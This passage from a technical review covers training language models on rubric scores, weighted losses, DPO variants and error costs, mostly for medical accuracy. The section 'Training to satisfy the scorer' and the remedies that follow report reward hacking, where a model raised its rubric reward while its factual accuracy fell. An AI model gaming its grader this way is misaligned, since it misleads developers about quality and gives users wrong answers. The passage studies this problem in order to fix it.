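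This is another reason to apply error weights when the program chooses its output, as Elkan recommended for classifiers. The program can then use any information it has about the user. A reward can also depend on the user, but the model can only learn to act on information it receives. If the prompt doesn't mention a pregnancy, the model has to ask about it or warn every user.

Rewarding a model for asking for necessary information is also difficult. Farrow and colleagues tried a criterion that penalizes failing to ask, and the grader applied it to about 45% of the unaltered answers. Some of those answers may have needed a question, but the criterion was useless for finding the planted errors.

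### Training to satisfy the scorer

A score that works well for comparing existing models can stop working when a developer trains a model to raise it. Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, with rubric scores as rewards. The grader was the relatively weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three leading models that had no part in the training checked the results.

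With the weak grader, the medical model's reward kept rising while the other models' scores leveled off. All three checking models rejected 39% of the criteria that the medical model had newly appeared to meet early in training, and 65% by the end. The grader's most common fault was giving credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. For example, a criterion might require both a drug and its maximum dose, and the grader might accept an answer that gave only the drug.

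The stronger grader made far fewer such mistakes, with rejection rates between 15% and 21%. However, although the checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78% of questions without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

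The likely cause is what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of their weight was on including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% on being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would prevent this, and they trained only one model in each setting.

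The problem could be worse for severity scores than for ordinary rubrics. If a scorer heavily penalizes wrong treatments but rarely detects wrong doses, a model could learn to give the right treatments with less and less reliable doses while its score keeps improving.

### Remedies and their results

In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger grader reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. Stopping training early can also limit the fall. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The two became more alike as the model learned to meet the rubric unprompted, and they were closest within 100 training steps of the point where the checking models' scores peaked. This comparison shows when to stop without running three extra graders, but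 it can't detect errors that the rubric leaves out.

Other researchers change the rubric or the way training uses it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues give the grader known biases so that they can see exactly when a model starts to exploit one.

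Farrow and colleagues added each of their 13 kinds of error to the rubrics as a separate criterion worth −7 points. The grader then caught 91% of the answers with invented evidence and 62% of those with wrong treatments, but only 31% of those with wrong doses and 17% of those with wrong thresholds. The 91% figure is misleading because the grader also flagged real research. When the researchers replaced the invented studies with real ones published after 2024, it called 29 of 30 fabricated, and it made the same mistake with 8 of 10 older studies. A model trained with this criterion might learn to avoid citing research at all.

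Searching for evidence worked better on doses. The researchers took 380 pairs of answers in which both answers had received the same rubric score. A program split each answer into claims and checked them with web searches. It caught 30 of the 36 wrong doses, but it also flagged the original text in 20 of those 36 cases. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of these flags may be correct. But if most are false alarms, a heavy penalty for unsupported doses would mainly teach the model to stop giving doses.

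## Can weighted losses replace preference fine-tuning, or only add to it?

Rubrics, claim checkers and reward models all turn an output into a score. A developer can train on that score in two ways. Preference fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning or DPO to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A simpler method keeps the likelihood loss and gives high-scoring outputs more weight. In theory, the two can produce the same model.

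### The same target

RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, give the best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. No other model does better than $\pi^*$, because the objective equals $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the trained model $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

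Suppose a developer samples outputs from the starting model, gives each one the weight $\exp(r/\beta)$ and trains on them with a weighted likelihood loss. As with token weights, each learned probability is proportional to the output's frequency times its weight, so the result is again $\pi^*$.

The table applies this to the medicine label, with the reward equal to minus the cost and $\beta$ set to 10.

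| Output | Cost | Starting probability | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not take with alcohol" | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| "Don't take with alcohol" | 1 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| "Take with alcohol" | 25 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The probability of the reversed warning falls from 45% to about 6%, and the harmless paraphrase becomes more likely. With $\beta$ set to 5, the reversed warning would fall to 0.6%. Weights on reference tokens could not separate a paraphrase from a reversal in this way. Here each possible output has its own weight, but a person or program has to score every sample.

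As $\beta$ approaches zero, the model puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse and considers it a flaw of plain reward maximization. Even with a larger $\beta$, both methods distort calibrated probabilities. Someone who knew the rewards and $\beta$ could still recover the original probabilities by dividing by the weights.

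### Why the results differ in practice

The equivalence assumes an unlimited number of samples. Suppose a model gives the correct dose of a rare drug 1% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct dose and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ is 0.1, so a correct answer has about 22,000 times the weight of a wrong one. In theory, training should raise the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 99.6%. But a set of 20 samples contains no correct answer about 82% of the time. All the weights are then equal, and the model trains on its own wrong doses. If one sample in 100 is correct, that sample carries more than 99% of the weight, so training also reinforces any other mistakes in it.

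Reinforcement learning also teaches a model nothing when 20 sampled answers are equally wrong. But if one is correct, training makes that answer more likely to appear in later samples, so the training data improves in a way that a fixed dataset can't.

A model trained with weighted likelihood also learns little from failures, because a positive weight can only raise a sampled output's score, by a larger or smaller amount. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a choice between two levers. The left lever succeeds half the time and the right one always does. If someone picks levers at random and we keep only the successes, two thirds of the remaining examples use the right lever. A model trained on them chooses the right lever two thirds of the time and succeeds five times out of six. The best policy would always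 choose the right lever, but filtering has removed every example of the left one failing.

To fix this, they weight each success by how much more likely the current model is to make that choice than the source of the data was. After the first round, a success with the right lever counts twice as much as one with the left, so the model's probability of choosing the right lever rises to 80%, then to 89%, and approaches 100%. The same process can make a model settle on one answer too early, so they cap the weights.

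*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* also explains why unweighted training on curated examples works. Such training maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward, derived from the inequality $x \geq 1 + \ln x$, where $x$ is the current model's probability of an output divided by the output's probability under the source of the data. The two sides are equal at a ratio of 1, but at a ratio of 10 the right side is only about 3.3. The bound on the true reward therefore loosens as the model moves away from its data.

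*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same trade-off. Removing bad outputs from the data stops them from destabilizing training, but it keeps the model close to whatever produced the data. The developer then has to draw new samples to make further progress.

The two methods become more alike when the model trains on new samples. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) considers a model that trains on its own outputs after a program has accepted them as valid. These updates have the same direction as those of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest.

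### How much new samples help

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of new samples within preference fine-tuning. They first proved that, under idealized assumptions, RLHF and DPO reach the same solution when the reward model and the language model can represent the same functions. They then compared two versions of DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with the same loss and training settings. The offline version trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 new summaries per post, and used the best and worst as a new pair.

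The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |

Running offline DPO for twice as long raised the smaller model's score to only 52.2%, so extra training doesn't explain the difference. Swamy and colleagues found the most support for the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model can learn to judge from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only for models that score well under that fairly simple judge.

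The same may be true of many factual errors, since checking a dose against a drug label is easier than remembering it. But this is a reason to sample and score new outputs, which a developer can also do with weighted likelihood.

### Tests of weighted likelihood

The broadest early comparison, by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used scores during pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to prevent three faults: offensive text, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. A program scored each sentence or line of the training text. They compared ordinary likelihood training with five alternatives:

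- **Filtering** drops documents with low average scores.
- **Reward-weighted regression** multiplies each segment's loss by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is its score.
- **Advantage-weighted regression** does the same after subtracting an estimate of the expected score.
- **Unlikelihood training** lowers the probability of the tokens in low-scoring segments.
- **Conditional training** puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each segment. When the model is in use, the program starts the text with the "good" marker.

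Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and roughly matched ordinary training on general language tests. Filtering was also good at preventing the faults, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. Unlikelihood training worked well against offensive text but only slightly against the other faults.

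Both weighted losses reduced the faults only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable, although they did at least as well as conditional training on a test of writing working code.

Conditional training may suit misconceptions too, since it lets a model learn about bad text without imitating it by default, but Korbak and colleagues did not test it on false statements. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for fine-tuning, but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. Their models were very small by current standards, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

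Qin and Springenberg got better results from their weights. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult problems with worked solutions written by a Gemini model. The weighted version solved 66.7% of the problems on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. It scored 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 60.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

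The evidence for an improvement on AIME is weak. The gain is three problems out of 30, and on the first AIME paper of 2025, the weighted version solved one problem fewer out of 15 (53.3% compared with 60.0%), according to Qin and Springenberg's model card.

A solution gets more weight if the model has come to favor it during training, not if a mistake in it would matter more. In statistics, "importance weighting" means correcting for a difference between the source of the data and the distribution of interest. Qin and Springenberg did not have access to Gemini's probabilities, so they compared the model being trained with its own starting point.

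Their robot-control experiments are more informative about graded scores, because every example came with a measure of quality. In one version, better examples appeared more often in the training data, and another added importance weights. The table shows average scores over three simulated walking and running tasks, where 100 is about expert level. Conservative Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method for fixed datasets.

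| Training | Mixed-quality data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best 10% | 57.6 | 104.2 |
| Same, with better examples repeated | 63.5 | 103.6 |
| Same, with importance weights as well | 67.2 | 104.2 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 72.6 | 101.9 |

When all the data came from experts, weighting the examples did no better than simple imitation. With data of mixed quality, like most of the text that language models learn from, grading the examples helped. Reinforcement learning did better, perhaps because it also used the poor examples.

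*Features as Rewards* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with weighted supervised fine-tuning as ways to reduce hallucinations. Both methods trained Gemma 3 12B to correct or retract its own false statements. The reinforcement learning rewards came from probes that read the model's internal activity. The supervised version trained on corrections and retractions, with the loss on retractions multiplied by 0.65 to match their weight in the reinforcement learning reward. It improved on the original model but did not do as well as reinforcement learning. This was a side experiment, with a single training run for the supervised version.

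### Preference pairs from fact checks

Preference fine-tuning doesn't have to use people's preferences. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) created preference pairs by scoring answers for accuracy. They had Llama models write short biographies and answer medical questions, then used GPT-3.5 to split each answer into claims. In one version, a program checked the claims against Wikipedia. In the other, they turned each claim into a question, asked the Llama model that question 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. They preferred the answer whose claims scored higher on average, and trained the models on the resulting pairs with DPO.

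This produces a lot of training data from very few prompts. Ten biographies for each of 296 people yield up to 13,320 pairs. Human fact-checking would have been much slower, at about nine minutes per biography.

The 7-billion-parameter model trained with fact-checking had a 58% lower rate of false claims in biographies, and a 40% lower rate in medical answers, than Llama-2-chat, which had gone through ordinary RLHF. Training on preference pairs based on Wikipedia was the only method Tian and colleagues tested that produced both more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones than supervised fine-tuning on both tasks.

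Ordinary preference fine-tuning can increase factual errors. In *FLAME* (2024), Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues reported that standard alignment training often led models to state more false facts, partly because reward models favored long, detailed answers. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 20 claims contains two false ones on average, while an answer with ten contains one. A rater who doesn't check the facts may still prefer the longer answer.

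The fact-checked pairs don't reflect how serious each error is, because every claim counts equally. A medical answer with nine correct claims and a tenfold dosing error is preferred to one with eight correct claims and two wrong dates. A developer could fix this by weighting the claims by severity before choosing the preferred answer.

Training on whole-answer pairs also favors some false claims and disfavors some true ones. If the preferred answer has nine true claims and one false one, and the rejected answer has six true claims and four false ones, DPO raises the probability of one false claim and lowers that of six true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) uses a program to label each sentence as correct or incorrect, then trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

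More recent systems have moved from fixed preference pairs to repeated sampling and checking. In the BALTO experiments on financial questions, for example, DPO on fixed pairs left hallucinations in far more answers than reinforcement learning with claim checks did.

### Requiring a larger margin for worse errors

Like the later severity term in *Beyond Seeing*, DPO with an offset requires a larger margin when the rejected answer is much worse. Amini and colleagues subtract an offset $\Delta_r$:

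$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \Delta_r\right), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The offset grows with the difference in quality between the two answers, and in the main experiments it is the logarithm of that difference. The idea comes from the softmax margin, an older cost-sensitive method.

For the medicine label, the preferred answer, "Do not take with alcohol", differs in cost from its paraphrase by 1, so the offset for that pair is $\ln 1 = 0$. It differs from the reversed warning by 25, so the offset is $\ln 25$, or about 3.2. At the start of training, the update for the reversed warning is about 1.9 times as large as the update for the paraphrase. The gap then widens, because the update for the paraphrase shrinks sooner. Once the model strongly favors the preferred answer, an offset of $\ln 25$ has almost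 the same effect as giving that pair 25 times the weight.

Like other weights, however, the offset can lose its effect as training continues if the same answer always wins. The logarithm also makes the offset negative when the quality scores differ by less than 1, so the scale of the scores matters.

Amini and colleagues compared the two losses on three tasks:

- **Positive film reviews:** They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large with different settings and looked at which models gave the best trade-off between positive sentiment and staying close to the starting model. With 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, all the best trade-offs came from the version with an offset. With 7,500 pairs, 66% did.
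- **Less toxic text:** With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ordinary DPO barely reduced toxicity in a 2.7-billion-parameter model, while the offset version cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, the results were much closer.
- **Summaries:** The offsets came from people's ratings on a seven-point scale. In direct comparisons on 100 posts, GPT-4 preferred the offset version's summaries to those of ordinary DPO between 48% and 62% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. The average over five temperatures was 53.6%.

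The offset helped most when data were scarce and a program could score the fault directly. The gain on summaries is so small that it could be partly due to chance. None of the tasks measured false claims, and all the models are old.

Weights can also reflect how far to trust a preference label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reversed some labels at random and compared the resulting models with a model trained by DPO on clean labels. A win rate of 50% would mean that the wrong labels did no harm. Ordinary DPO's win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels reversed and 34.5% with 30% reversed, while the weighted method's win rate stayed steady. But raters who overlook a confident falsehood make systematic mistakes, and if most of them make the same one, the wrong label may look reliable.

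### Where a rejected answer goes wrong

An offset changes how strongly a pair counts, but DPO still penalizes every token of the rejected answer. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives each of those tokens a weight without using error labels.

For each token in the rejected answer, they calculate how the model's parameters would have to change to make that token more likely. They compare this direction with the one that would make the preferred answer more likely, and with the average direction for all the preferred answers in the data. If the token's direction is similar to either, penalizing the token would also harm behavior that the developer wants to keep, so the token gets a low weight. With $s_t$ as the larger of the two similarity scores, the weight is

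$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The number inside $\sigma$ is always between −1 and 1, so every weight is between 0.27 and 0.73. Ordinary DPO gives every token a weight of 1.

In Dutulescu and colleagues' examples, high weights tend to appear where the rejected answer first goes wrong. One rejected answer turns a gene's name into a made-up drug combination. The token that begins the error has a high weight, and the tokens that merely complete the name have low ones. In a chemistry answer, "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. Training with Annotations similarly concentrates its penalty on the first wrong token, but it needed professional translators to mark the errors.

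The main comparison used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained on about 209,000 preference pairs. Across 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge, the model averaged 42.0% with the token weights and 41.0% with ordinary DPO. On GPQA, though, it scored 29.8% with the weights and 33.3% with DPO. The comparison is also uneven because the weighted method used five times DPO's learning rate.

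A second experiment used the same learning rate for both methods and varied $\beta$. They did about equally well when $\beta$ was large. DPO did best at around 0.02 and almost completely collapsed at 0.002. The weighted method did best at 0.002, where it beat DPO's best result. To find out why, the researchers tried two other sets of weights at $\beta = 0.002$.

| Weights on the rejected answer's tokens | Average score |
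|---|---|
| Based on gradients | 47.8% |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7% |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.5% |

Giving every token the same weight of about one half prevented most of the collapse, so much of the benefit comes from penalizing rejected answers less. Choosing the right tokens added 2.1 points. More than half of that came from one coding test, HumanEval+, where the score rose from 62.4% to 75.4%. In mathematics, the choice of tokens made almost no difference.

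The method therefore helps somewhat to locate errors, but it doesn't grade them. The highest possible weight is only 2.7 times the lowest, and a token's weight depends on how the token affects the preferred answer, not on what a reader might do with it. Dutulescu and colleagues did not test open-ended answers, so they have no results on hallucinations or helpfulness. Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run, but developers can reuse the weights in later runs on the same data.

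### What error costs leave out

The case for replacing preference fine-tuning is strongest when a program can check what matters. If a developer has a reliable checker for doses, there is little reason to ask people which of two answers they prefer, since experiments by Hosking and colleagues showed that people often don't notice the wrong one.

Most of what people want from an answer goes beyond avoiding errors. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" contains no false claims, but it doesn't help the user. A developer can penalize refusals, as UtilityBench does, but then needs to decide which questions deserve an answer and how full it should be. When someone asks for help with a letter of condolence, a cold reply and a kind one may both be free of errors. Both would then receive the same penalty, so training on penalties alone would not teach the model to favor the kind one.

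Many of these tasks have no reference answer, and people find it hard to score an output on its own. Amini and colleagues give the example of a summary, whose quality depends on coherence, faithfulness and conciseness. People can usually say which of two summaries they prefer without deciding how much each quality should count.

Preferences and error costs can work together. If $r$ is the reward learned from preferences, $C$ is the cost of an output's errors and $\lambda$ sets how much the costs count, the best solution becomes

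$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda\,C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The first two factors describe a model after ordinary preference fine-tuning. In theory, a developer can sample answers from a finished chatbot and train it on them with weights of $\exp(-\lambda C/\beta)$. The result would be the same as training on preferences and costs together, and the samples would include the chatbot's own mistakes. The practical limits on weighted likelihood still apply, so reinforcement learning with new samples is likely to work better if the developer has the resources for it.

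Choosing $\lambda$ is the difficult part. Suppose people prefer a friendly answer with a wrong dose to a curt, correct one 82% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.5. If the wrong dose has a weight of 25, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 subtracts 2.5 from the friendly answer's reward, so the correct answer scores higher. A spelling mistake with a weight of 1 would subtract only 0.1, so a friendly answer with a misspelling would still score higher than the curt one. But with a $\lambda$ of 0.05, the friendly answer with the wrong dose would also score higher.

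A reward for style can outweigh a penalty for errors if the developer balances them badly. This may have happened in the customer support trial by Stoianov and colleagues, where the version with an added reward for matching the operators' style made more critical errors than the final agent.
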